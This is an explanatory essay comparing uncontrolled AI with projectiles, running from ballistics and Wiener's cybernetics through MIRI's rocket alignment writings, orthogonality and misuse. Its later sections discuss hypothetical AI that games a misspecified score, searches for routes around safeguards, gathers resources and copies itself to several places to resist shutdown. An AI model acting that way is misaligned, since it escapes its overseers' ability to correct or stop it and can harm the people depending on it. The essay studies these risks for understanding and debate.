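# How far uncontrolled AI resembles an uncontrolled projectile

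## Thrown objects, self-guiding machines and AI systems

A projectile is an object set in motion by an outside push or its own engine, such as a shell, a bullet or a rocket. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to a rocket that nobody can steer or a badly aimed gun. Some who dismiss the warnings use the same comparisons, arguing that a rocket doesn't intend to harm anyone. The comparisons imply, for instance, that a small mistake at the start will become a large one, or that nobody can call the system back. Whether these inferences hold depends on facts about both projectiles, which are simpler, and AI.

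### A shell and its launch

Suppose a gun fires a shell over level ground, and leave out the air. OpenStax's *Projectile Motion*, part of a free university physics textbook, derives the distance at which the shell lands:

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

Here R is the range, v the speed at which the shell leaves the barrel, θ the barrel's angle above the horizontal and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 100 m/s and 45 degrees, sin(2θ) is 1, its maximum, and the range is 10,000 / 9.8, or about 1,020 m. The flight lasts about 14 seconds.

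Launch speed, launch angle and gravity completely determine the shell's motion, according to Nave on the physics reference site HyperPhysics. Speed and angle are set when the shell leaves the barrel, and gravity stays constant, so the formula includes nothing that happens during the 14-second flight. If the target drives off in that time, the shell still lands in the same place.

Launch errors persist in the same way, but they do not all matter equally. A charge that gives 1% too much speed sends the shell about 20 m too far, because range grows with the square of speed. Pointing the barrel one degree to the side makes the shell land about 18 m wide. At 45 degrees, one degree too much elevation shortens the range by less than a metre, because range hardly changes with angle there. The launch fully determines where this shell lands, but not every small launch error causes a large miss.

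NASA's *Ballistic Flight Equations* explains that drag depends on the square of the speed and on the density of the air, which varies with weather and altitude. Drag makes a real shell fall short of 1,020 m, but the shell is still ballistic in the sense that matters for comparisons with AI, because the launch and outside forces fix its path and nothing on board corrects it.

### The anti-aircraft problem

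A shell cannot correct its path, so anyone who fires at a moving target has to make all corrections before firing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered to help with American war research in September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, and soon took up this problem. Wiener (1948) recalled in *Cybernetics* that aeroplanes by then flew at an appreciable fraction of a shell's speed, so the gun had to point at a place the plane had not yet reached. The historian of science Peter Galison said in an interview that the shell took up to 20 seconds to get there (Najafi and Galison, 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*).

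Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict the plane's position. The simplest method was to extend its course in a straight line, but a pilot who has seen the first shell burst will probably zigzag. Still, too sharp a turn can knock the pilot unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and people under fire tend to do what they have practised. This gave some hope of predicting the next stretch of the path from the last one. The device modelled one pilot's flying statistically over several tens of seconds and projected it forward. Its predictions never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and Pickering records in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success.

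It also produced, as a by-product, a theory in which Wiener treated the pilot and the gunner alike, as devices that keep reducing the gap between where something is and where it should be. Wiener observed that when someone picks up a pencil, the movement keeps reducing the distance that remains, without the person willing each muscle to contract. If people work this way, a fault in the mechanism should show up as an illness. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for things and then swing back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth answered at once that some do. Physicians called the condition purpose tremor and often found it together with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. The three then wrote a paper.

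### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour by what acts on an object and what the object does to its surroundings, without considering how the object is built inside. They form their categories by repeatedly dividing behaviour in two.

They first classify behaviour as active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside. A thrown object is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only controls energy that remains external to it. By this test a shell in flight is also passive, whereas a rocket is active because it burns its own fuel. The rocket's engine does not give it a goal or a means of steering.

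Active behaviour then divides into purposeful and purposeless. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. Rosenblueth and his two colleagues reject the idea that all machines are purposeful. Designers of a roulette wheel want it to have no goal. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any particular final position. Somebody may use a gun for a definite purpose, but it fires just as well at random, so the goal is the person's and not part of how the gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works. The three conceded that their definition was vague, and philosophers later criticised it as far too broad.

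Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. In the 1943 paper, "feedback" means negative feedback, in which the remaining error relative to a goal controls what the object does next. Engineers also use the word for an amplifier that returns part of its output to its input to strengthen the signal. A snake striking at a frog has a goal, but the strike is over before a signal from the eye could change it. This is the paper's closest example from nature to an aimed shot. The torpedo is a guided projectile that keeps using signals from its target to correct its path, which works better, especially when the target moves.

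The last split is between behaviour that involves prediction and behaviour that doesn't. An amoeba moves towards wherever the source attracting it is now, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat has to predict only the mouse's path. A person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone, as anti-aircraft gunners had to do with aircraft and shells.

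Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that each split singles out one feature rather arbitrarily and that other classifications are possible. Theirs suits the comparisons with AI because it separates having power, having a goal and being able to correct course, which the phrase "out of control" lumps together even though a thing can have one without the next.

### Eight metres off course

Feedback lets a guided projectile correct errors that an unguided shell cannot. If a gust shifts a shell 8 m to the side without changing its direction or speed, the shell lands 8 m from where it would have landed. If the gust also leaves it drifting, the error grows. If a guided projectile is shifted by the same 8 m and removes half of its remaining error at each step, the error falls to 4 m after one step and to under a centimetre after ten.

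More generally, if a device removes a fraction k of its error at each step, an initial error e₀ becomes, after n steps,

eₙ = e₀ (1 − k)ⁿ

With k = 0 the device behaves like the shell, and with k above 1 it overcorrects. At k = 1.5 the error alternates sides but shrinks (8, −4, 2, −1 m). At k = 2.5 it grows (8, −12, 18, −27 m), and the device never reaches the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this failure in a machine that chases a moving light, which overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots further. They compare it to a patient whose hand shakes more and more as a glass of water nears the mouth.

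Feedback can also work perfectly and still do harm, because the error in the formula is the distance from the goal the device is tracking, which may not be the goal its owner intended. If a torpedo has locked on to the wrong ship and someone pushes it 8 m back towards the right course, it measures an error of 8 m and corrects it, leaving 4 m of the push, then 2, then 1.

### AI models and agents

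Machines that learn from their errors are nearly as old as this theory. In the 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener described a checkers program that gave weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces on each side, and chose the move with the highest total. It occasionally recalculated the weights based on the games it had won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat its programmer.

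Developers train today's AI models with a similar loop on a vastly larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore do many different tasks. Developers build these systems in several stages. A model that writes text is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, roughly speaking, it receives a passage and predicts the next word. The training program measures how far the prediction was from the word that actually follows, then nudges the numbers in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text. In later stages, known as post-training, developers commonly have the model attempt answers or whole tasks, score the attempts,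 and nudge the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Feedback shapes a model before the public uses it. Training reduces the model's distance from a correct prediction or a high score, and the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. After release, the model's parameters usually stay fixed until the developer trains a new version, and in that one respect releasing a model somewhat resembles launching a projectile.

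A chatbot that gives one answer and stops is a little like the striking snake. An AI agent is a system that chooses actions for their effects. In current products, it is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, over many steps. When a user wants a faulty program repaired, the agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits the code again. The numbers inside the model need not change during this work, but the remaining error controls the next action, which is feedback in the 1943 paper's sense. Whether such a system has a goal of its own is disputed. The more modest term "goal pursuit" refers only to observable behaviour that changes with circumstances so as to reach the same result.

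### What "uncontrolled" can mean

An AI system's capability is how well it can bring about results, whatever they are. Its alignment is how closely what it pursues matches what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the lack of that match. A system can be very capable but poorly aligned, or the reverse.

"Uncontrolled AI" can mean a system that is badly aimed. People may be watching it and able to stop it, but training has left it pursuing something they did not intend. The phrase can also mean a system that is unsupervised, whether its aims are good or bad, because nobody checks what it does or nobody could step in soon enough. Agents raise this worry in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that because they act with limited oversight, it is harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. In its most alarming sense, the phrase describes a system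 that acts to keep people from correcting it or switching it off.

Nobody can steer a shell once it is in the air, even if it was badly aimed. The shell cannot resist, because nothing in it responds to what people do. A torpedo that has locked on to the wrong ship resists in a minimal sense when it corrects its course after a push, though it does nothing to prevent the next push. AI systems can also escape control without resisting. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose numbers anyone may download, after its release, however reliably it follows instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, without specifying how that situation comes about.

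### What an argument from analogy must show

Among the usual comparisons for uncontrolled AI, an unsteered rocket stands for power that has outgrown people's ability to direct it, a badly aimed gun for an early mistake that nobody can take back, and an approaching asteroid for a large danger that people can see coming. Each comparison relies on a form of argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out: two things are alike in certain known respects, the first has some further feature, and so the second has that feature or a similar one.

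Irrelevant similarities do not strengthen an argument by analogy, however many there are. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Frozen lakes in Antarctica contain microbes, and Mars today is more like those lakes than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, because it is frozen too. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for having had it.

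The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that the features two cases share must be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer, and that the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin inferred that pointed rods would attract lightning from a dozen properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, without knowing of any causal link between those properties and the attraction. It is also impossible to decide which differences are essential before knowing what the analogy is meant to prove. Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for both points. It requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the further feature. It also requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could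 hold in the new case, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

A comparison between AI and a projectile supports a conclusion about AI only if the feature they share is the one that produces the outcome. A shell lands 18 m wide because the barrel pointed one degree to the side and nothing corrected the path afterwards. Anyone who argues from the gun to AI therefore has to show that errors in AI also go uncorrected, and adding that AI is fast and powerful does not help. More speed carries a shell further whichever way the barrel points, so an argument from the rocket's engine has to show that more capability carries an AI system's errors further. A shell has no feedback and so never dodges the people who try to stop it, but this is no reassurance about an AI agent, which does have feedback.

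## The view that AI is power without steering

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, compares AI development to building a rocket whose engine gets stronger every year while nobody works on the steering. The physicist Max Tegmark adopted the comparison and split it into three parts. Power is how well AI can accomplish complex goals, steering is people's ability to make it adopt and keep the goals they want, and the destination is the kind of society they hope to reach with its help. Tegmark thinks almost nobody discusses the destination.

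Uncontrolled AI, like a rocket, can do harm without malice. Tegmark points out that people drove the West African black rhinoceros to extinction because they were cleverer than the animals and wanted other things, not because they hated them. People learned to live with fire and cars by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher and the seat belt. Tegmark calls learning from mistakes a poor strategy for a technology as powerful as nuclear weapons, and prefers the example of Apollo 11. NASA worked through everything that could go wrong before it put three people on top of tanks of explosive fuel.

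### What a Moon landing takes

Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, when he wrote *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* around the start of 2016. He imagines a civilisation that learned to fly before it had calculus or any theory of how planets and moons move. It now wants to land people on the Moon.

In Soares's comparison with a Moon mission, building a rocket that goes up corresponds to making AI more capable. Safety engineering prevents the rocket from exploding and keeps the crew alive, with strong materials, an escape system and life support. In AI, it includes making a program's inner workings understandable to people and building alarms that warn operators of a failure. Target selection means choosing where on the Moon to land or, for AI, deciding what to use a powerful system for, which is partly a question of moral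 philosophy. Alignment theory, MIRI's own subject, means finding a path to the chosen spot, whichever spot that is. For AI, it is the study of how to direct a powerful system towards a particular goal, even in principle. Soares also mentions strategy research, which in a space race would mean keeping the competition from setting off a nuclear war.

Soares separates alignment theory from safety engineering because success at one does not bring success at the other. A civilisation with enough money and patience might learn by trial and error to send rockets into space without any exploding, but still be unable to get them to a particular place, such as the Moon.

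Soares thought that learning to steer reliably in some chosen direction was harder than then choosing a crater to aim for. MIRI therefore set itself a test that left aside what is good for people. The test was whether someone with an extremely powerful computer, an internet connection, an automated factory and a great deal of money could program the computer to reliably make as much diamond as possible. Soares thought that anyone who could do this would have completed a large share of alignment research.

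### Why pointing at the Moon does not get you there

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, turned the imaginary civilisation into a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in October 2018. Its characters have aeroplanes and believe that the Sun circles the Earth. Alfonso, a sceptic, has heard that Beth's institute is worried about evil spirits taking over "spaceplanes", or perhaps about ill-intentioned people building them. Beth replies that the worry is that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky. A rocket launched with its nose lined up with the Moon would not arrive there, whether Google, the US government or North Korea launched it, and whether its builders meant well or ill.

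Beth is right about real rockets. Apollo 11 took about three days to reach the Moon, and in that time the Moon moves some 265,000 km along its orbit. Alfonso then suggests aiming ahead of it, as anti-aircraft gunners aimed ahead of a plane. Beth answers that this fails too, and it does, because the Earth's gravity bends the rocket's path all the way. Alfonso finally proposes fitting steering fins, keeping the Moon in the window and steering back whenever the rocket strays. Beth suspects that fins stop working high up, where there is in fact no air for them to push against. A rocket can make small adjustments to a nearly correct course, but it cannot turn round like an aeroplane if it is badly off course.

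Keeping the Moon in the window is feedback in the sense of the 1943 paper, but it reduces the angle between the nose and the Moon, which does not determine where the rocket ends up. If a spacecraft in orbit fires its engine to push itself towards another craft ahead of it, it climbs into a higher, slower orbit and falls behind. Pilots need a theory of orbits to know which correction brings them closer. Yudkowsky's version of the comparison is therefore stronger than the usual one, because it does not treat AI as ballistic. Beth expects the pilot to steer during the flight and says that nobody proposes firing a perfectly aimed rocket and walking away.

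Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever, assuming a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. Alfonso finds this absurd, since nobody will launch real rockets from cannons. Beth agrees that nobody will, but argues that anyone who knew how to land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it.

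Yudkowsky leaves the answer out. A ball fired horizontally stays in orbit if it falls exactly as fast as the ground curves away beneath it, which requires a speed of

v = √(g r)

With g at 9.8 m/s² and the Earth's radius r at 6,371 km, the orbital speed near the surface is about 7.9 km/s. In one second at that speed, the ball falls 4.9 m, and the ground drops by the same amount over the 7.9 km the ball travels. The range formula for level ground cannot produce this answer, however precisely it is calculated, because it assumes a flat Earth. It gives a landing point for every speed and angle, and a range of zero for a horizontal shot from ground level.

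Beth calls the cannonball puzzle "tiling positions", after a problem that MIRI was working on. An AI system that rewrites its own program would need to establish that the new version will pursue the same goal, even though the new version is cleverer and its exact actions are therefore unpredictable. Researchers called systems that manage this "tiling agents", since each version repeats the last one's goal like tiles on a floor. Calculus, which the dialogue calls "logical undiscreteness", stands for a theory of logical uncertainty, which is about how to reason when there isn't time to work out everything that follows from what one knows. Soares explains in his MIRI essay that the best theories of rational agents avoided this difficulty by assuming that agents instantly know every logical consequence of their knowledge. No computer can do this, so the theories did not fit any machine that people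 could build.

Beth is much more confident about failure than any of this justifies. If a proposal sounds plausible and nobody has explained convincingly why it would fail, she puts its chance of reaching the Moon at roughly 0%. She might give 85% to one that seems extremely solid, in the best conditions. Such pessimism is reasonable for an uncorrected shot at a small, distant target, because almost every direction is wrong. Whether it is reasonable for AI depends on how many ways of training a system give acceptable results, which we can't learn from a story about rockets.

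### Rocket, space probe and cryptography

In his Stanford University talk *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky (2016) compared the difficulty of alignment to that of rockets, space probes and cryptography, each for a different reason.

Rockets are difficult because a launch puts enormous stress on every part, which breaks things that hold up in ordinary engineering. Yudkowsky expected something similar when people run an algorithm that is more intelligent than they are. Methods that were good enough for a robot staggering across a room might then fail.

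A space probe is difficult to get right because engineers can't reach it after launch. They can send it new software, but if a fault stops it from receiving updates, they have lost it. AI developers might likewise have only one attempt, though many people dispute this.

Cryptographers have to allow for an intelligent opponent who will look for the one weakness they missed. According to MIRI's transcript *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky did not think an AI system working as intended would be an opponent. But a powerful search for ways to reach a goal can find routes that the designers never thought of, including routes around their safeguards. Yudkowsky advised designing a system to be safe even if it suddenly became all-powerful, though nobody expects that to happen. If a system would do harm given more power, its program is already searching for harmful options, and people are relying on it to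 find none.

The slides sum this up as a "cryptographic rocket probe". Shells and unsteered rockets do not search for anything, so the comparison with cryptography already goes beyond projectiles.

### What became of the mathematics

Soares and Yudkowsky wrote these texts between about 2015 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. They mostly had in mind a future system that would calculate which action best served an explicitly written goal. MIRI wanted to understand such a system on paper first, assuming unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky argued that if you can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, you are confused about what the work is, and that once you can, you need only faster algorithms. In chess, for example, 47 years passed between a solution on paper and a machine that played well.

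MIRI's researchers found a logical obstacle that kept an agent from trusting a successor that used equally powerful mathematics. They also showed that a system of probabilities can describe itself with arbitrarily small error, which a definition of truth cannot do. But companies built today's models without waiting for such a theory, and the models have no written goal for anyone to inspect.

According to a transcription of his 2023 TED talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky described the effort to start this work early as a personal failure and said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. He called for governments to track sales of AI chips and monitor data centres, though he did not expect them to. In a transcript of his question-and-answer session on the podcast Bankless, the host quotes someone from MIRI, apparently an executive director, as having given up hope but not the fight.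 MIRI has since turned mainly to arguing that people should stop racing to build AI smarter than themselves.

AI developers now have the engine in this comparison but not the celestial mechanics, as Soares described, which makes the comparison more relevant than it was in 2016. Yet they have also achieved a fair amount of steering by trial and error. One important technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and the technique made ChatGPT far more polite, as the scientist Michael Nielsen recounts (Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*). Its developers did not use a theory of tiling agents. If Beth's rule applied to systems at this level, the technique should have had almost no chance of working.

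A defender can reply that these rockets have not left the atmosphere, and that the fins' success in air is little evidence that they will work in space. Soares compared the edge of space to the boundary between narrow AI, which can do one kind of task, and general AI. Today's models can write programs, translate and answer questions about medicine, so by that standard they have at least entered the boundary zone, and the fins still work to some extent. The defender therefore has to put the boundary higher, at systems that outthink the people who check them. The methods may well fail there, but then the evidence from today's models has to come from cases in which checking is already difficult.

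Spaceflight can't directly test Beth's claim that theory has to come first, because in spaceflight it did. Newton described the orbiting cannonball in the 17th century, but 20th-century engineers still needed fuels that would not blow up on the launch pad and materials that could survive extreme heat and cold. Steam engines, by contrast, pumped water out of mines for about a century before anyone had a theory of heat engines, and many boilers exploded during that time.

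### Why power and direction can vary separately

According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. If so, a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily adopt good goals. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like two axes of a graph. Speed and angle are independent in this way in the range formula, so a gunner can change one without changing the other.

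In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky defended the slightly narrower claim that a machine can make arbitrarily good decisions in pursuit of any goal that a computer can actually evaluate, such as the number of paperclips or the amount of diamond in the world. In his argument, the machine predicts what each available action would lead to, scores the predicted results, and takes the action with the highest score. Better predictions therefore make it more powerful whatever the scoring rule is.

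A chess program's power to look ahead does not determine whether it plays to win. The program examines the positions that each move could lead to, scores them and picks the best move. If a programmer reverses every score, the program looks just as far ahead but plays skilfully to lose.

A very intelligent machine would presumably understand what its makers had meant, much as a good swindler understands what the victim wants. This understanding would improve the machine's predictions about people but would not, by itself, change its scoring rule.

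The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and people sometimes infer too much from it. A gunner can set speed and angle separately, but the same training gives an AI model both its abilities and whatever goals it has. A model that learns from human writing picks up a great deal about what people value as it becomes more capable, and later training can make use of that. Power and direction might therefore go together quite often in practice. The thesis removes one reason for confidence, the assumption that intelligence by itself leads to good goals. It doesn't show that developers will fail to give AI the goals they intend, which would take evidence about what training produces.

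### How far a small error goes

Suppose that developers do aim slightly wrong. If something flies a distance d in a straight line that is off by an angle θ, it misses by

m = d tan θ

For an error of one degree, tan θ is about 0.0175, so a shot misses by about 1.7 m at 100 m. At the Moon's average distance of 384,400 km, it misses the center by about 6,700 km. The Moon's radius is 1,737 km, so the shot passes about 5,000 km above the surface. To hit the Moon at all, the shot must be accurate to about a quarter of a degree.

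The miss is 1.7% of the distance in both cases. Whether it matters depends on the size of the target and on how far the projectile flies after its last correction. A shot that lands 1.7 m to the side misses a person but hits a barn. If the crew of a Moon rocket corrects its aim halfway and is again one degree off, the rocket misses by about 3,350 km. If the crew makes the last correction 10,000 km from the Moon, with the same one-degree error, the rocket misses by about 175 km.

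People who hold the steering view usually say that capability plays the part for AI that distance plays for a projectile. The Stanford talk offers a mechanism for this, which Yudkowsky calls edge instantiation. The slides quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that when a system maximises something that depends on only some of the variables it can influence, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad.

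Suppose an AI system divides a clinic's 100 working hours between treating patients and cleaning, and its score counts only treatment hours. The clinic's real value to patients is the square root of the product of treatment hours and cleaning hours, so a clinic with no cleaning is worth nothing. The hours start out evenly divided. A weak system finds ways to move only a few hours from cleaning to treatment, and a stronger one can move more.

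| Hours the system can move | Treatment | Cleaning | Score | Worth to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 55 | 45 | 55 | 49.7 |
| 30 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The scoring rule is the same in every row. With the weak system, patients lose less than 1% because of the flaw and nobody would notice it, while the strongest system gets a perfect score and ruins the clinic. This shows how more capability can carry the same error further, as the comparison with a rocket engine requires.

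Yudkowsky illustrates this with a fable about an AI system whose programmers want it to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people's lives better. When it gets smarter, it considers giving them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. When it gets smarter still, it looks for ways to make the brain produce its own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. At each stage, the programmers have tested the system and found that it works. MIRI's transcript compares this to drawing black and white balls from one barrel until you are sure of the mixture, then reaching into another barrel and pulling out a green one. Statistics from the first barrel don't apply to the second. Making a system smarter changes the barrel, because the system can now consider options that it couldn't during testing. The general term is distribution shift, a difference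 between the conditions of training or testing and those of use.

The clinic's score leaves out cleaning. If it had counted cleaning but given treatment 51% of the weight instead of half, the best score would come from 51 hours of treatment and 49 of cleaning, and patients would lose almost nothing however powerful the system was. So more capability makes some errors in a score much worse but leaves others small.

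### A death ray in a tunnel

The most extreme version of the steering view is Thane Ruthenis's *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, an online essay from no later than 2022. Ruthenis argues that a superintelligent system would kill everyone by accident unless it put a lot of effort into avoiding it. Ruthenis disagrees with people who think the danger lies in an AI system "wanting" things, and who would therefore feel safe with a machine that had no will.

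In one thought experiment, the reader is an engineer working for a man with a volcano lair who wants to blow up Jupiter. The engineer's team has found crystals that, when poked, emit a narrow beam that destroys whatever it touches. The beam's power grows extremely fast with the force of the poke, and its direction also changes with the force, in a way that looks random. The employer insists on firing from a cavern through a long tunnel.

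The engineer practises at low power until the team can predict the beam's direction at the next setting with 97% confidence, then fires at full power. The beam grazes the tunnel wall, the Earth explodes and everyone dies. Shielding doesn't help, because the beam goes through it. An off switch and a mechanism that turns the crystal back on target are both too slow, because the beam needs only an instant. Using several beams to cancel out each other's errors doesn't work exactly. The beam still hits the wall after the engineer has the crystal exorcised. The beam is too weak to destroy Jupiter at any setting the engineer knows how to aim.

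The exorcism illustrates Ruthenis's point about will, which is sound as far as it goes. A system can do enormous damage without wishing to, just as the clinic's scheduler would close the clinic without any grudge against patients. One commenter on the essay disagreed, writing that a general AI without volition would be incomparably safer because people could move slowly and build in stopping points. Another replied that in every year from 1990 to 2019, at least 97% of the world's deaths were not caused by anyone's volition. Most of those deaths were from disease and old age. They show that things without a will can kill, but not that a given machine would be equally dangerous if its will were removed. The same commenter made the more useful point that nobody has an account of volition in machines precise enough to say which machines have it.

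Ruthenis does not argue for the other premise, that the slightest error of aim is fatal. Ruthenis concedes that the analogy proves nothing, that a small misalignment might not destroy the world, and that AI may not have to be this dangerous to be useful. The essay is for readers who already accept the premise and want help seeing what is wrong with a particular safeguard. But the story depends entirely on that premise. Its beam destroys anything it touches, and the Earth surrounds the beam on every side but one.

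There is a simple condition under which the premise is false. Suppose that the score a system maximises differs from what people really value by at most some amount ε, for every option open to the system. The system picks the option with the highest score. The score can have overrated that option by at most ε, and underrated the truly best one by at most ε, so

value of the chosen option ≥ value of the best option − 2ε

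This holds however hard the system searches. If people would rate the best outcome at 100 and the score is never wrong by more than 1, they get an outcome they would rate at least 98.

The premise can be true only when the error is small for the options that people have tested and large for some option that a more powerful system can reach. In the clinic, the score matches the real worth exactly at the starting point and overstates it by 100 at the far end. So "a small error" can mean one that is small everywhere or one that looks small during testing. Ruthenis's conclusion requires the second kind, and it also requires the large errors to be deadly and to come too fast for anyone to react. Yudkowsky's fable gives a reason to fear the second kind, since nobody can check every option that a more intelligent system might think of. Whether real systems err in this way has to be tested by experiment.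 Unlike the engineer's beam, which is either deadly or useless, AI has proved useful for many things below the level at which any slip would be fatal.

### Power that is dangerous in anyone's hands

All these arguments imply that good steering would remove most of the danger. Nielsen, who writes about artificial superintelligence (ASI), thinks this is a mistake. A rocket that goes exactly where its owner sends it can still be a missile. ASI is AI that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task, and Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power it would give to people, or to machines that have escaped their control.

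Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders made sarin in the hope of bringing about the apocalypse. A well-aligned system would refuse, but somebody else can build a system that complies, or remove the restrictions from one that refuses. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

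The underlying question is whether the universe contains what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and easily made technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nielsen doesn't know whether it does. If it does, ASI would help people find it, however well each system obeyed its owner. Fire shows that immense destruction can be cheap, though people often feel it can't be. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, yet by one estimate the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. Nielsen thinks that making AI systems safe isn't enough to protect an unprepared world, just as making safe matches isn't enough to achieve fire safety.

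Nielsen goes further and says that work on alignment can increase the danger. Human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to sell, its success drew enormous sums into the race for ASI, and better alignment will keep making powerful systems more attractive as products. On this view, an extra researcher should almost never work on alignment, because companies will pay for it anyway, and laws, institutions and defences against dangerous technologies need the help more.

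Soares's MIRI essay allowed for part of this under target selection and strategy research, but it treated alignment as the neglected subject. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied to Nielsen that if a single ASI becomes dominant, no rival systems will be left for anyone to misuse. Everything would then depend on what that ASI pursues, which would make alignment the goal after all. Nielsen answered that even then alignment serves the larger goal of making ASI safe for humanity. He added that alignment work has probably both hastened the arrival of a dominant ASI and made it less likely that there will be only one.

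Byrnes's reply works only if one system wins, but another reply works even if there are many. The laws and institutions that Nielsen wants would act on people, setting who may own a powerful system and what they may do with it. If the owners cannot direct the system, those rules would not control what it does. It might then do great harm without any recipe for ruin, for instance because people had put it in charge of their power stations and factories. Nielsen accepts in a footnote that safe ASI requires aligned ASI. Nielsen and the alignment researchers still disagree about which kind of work is in shorter supply. That depends on how much alignment research the companies would pay for on their own, and whether its methods would still work on systems more intelligent than the people checking them.

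## The view that AI is a pursuer and so worse than a projectile

Many people who worry about AI find the comparison too reassuring, because an unsteered rocket may land on a town but does nothing to stop people from shooting it down first. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI system that planned well and had a goal its makers never intended would work against people trying to contain it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws the same contrast with oil spills.

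The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further in an interview with Nathan Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. He argues that every earlier technology was a tool. People who invent an atom bomb still decide which cities to bomb, whereas an AI system can start to make such decisions itself. Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this way of thinking erroneous. Harari overstates how new this ability is, since a homing torpedo already determines which ship it hits after its crew launches it. AI is also not the first hazard to respond to countermeasures. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, but they do so over many generations, through chance mutations. An AI system that could plan might respond to a countermeasure before anyone had put it in place.

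### Four things a shell cannot do

A shell contains no model of the people it threatens, who can track the first part of its flight, calculate the rest and get out of the way. A chess program contains a simple model of its opponent. For each possible move, it examines the replies and assumes the opponent will choose the one that is worst for the program, so a trap that relies on the program missing an obvious reply will fail.

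An onlooker can predict where a shell will land from its path. With a pursuer, the outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Someone playing a strong chess program, for example, usually can't predict its next move but can easily predict who will win. People facing a capable AI system with a bad goal might likewise know roughly where things were heading without knowing which action to guard against.

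A shell also cannot refuel. One that weighs 10 kg and leaves the barrel at 100 m/s carries 50,000 joules of kinetic energy, and drag only takes energy away. A system that could earn money might rent more computers and use them to earn more. If its resources grow by a fraction g each month, then after n months it has

Rₙ = R₀ (1 + g)ⁿ

An uncontrolled AI system whose resources grow by 10% a month will have almost ten times as much after two years, but one that spends more than it earns and loses 10% a month will have only 8% left. The ability to acquire resources is therefore dangerous only in a system that can make a profit while competing with companies, criminals and other AI systems.

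Destroying a shell in the air ends the danger, but an AI system consists of numbers and code, which can exist in many places at once. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that a goal-pursuing system would store copies of its data in several places, because damage is usually local. If people had a 95% chance of finding and stopping each copy, independently of the others, their chance of stopping all 20 copies in a set of 20 would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But if all 20 run in the same company's data centre, one decision can stop them together. Large models are also harder to hide than an ordinary computer virus, because they need specialised hardware.

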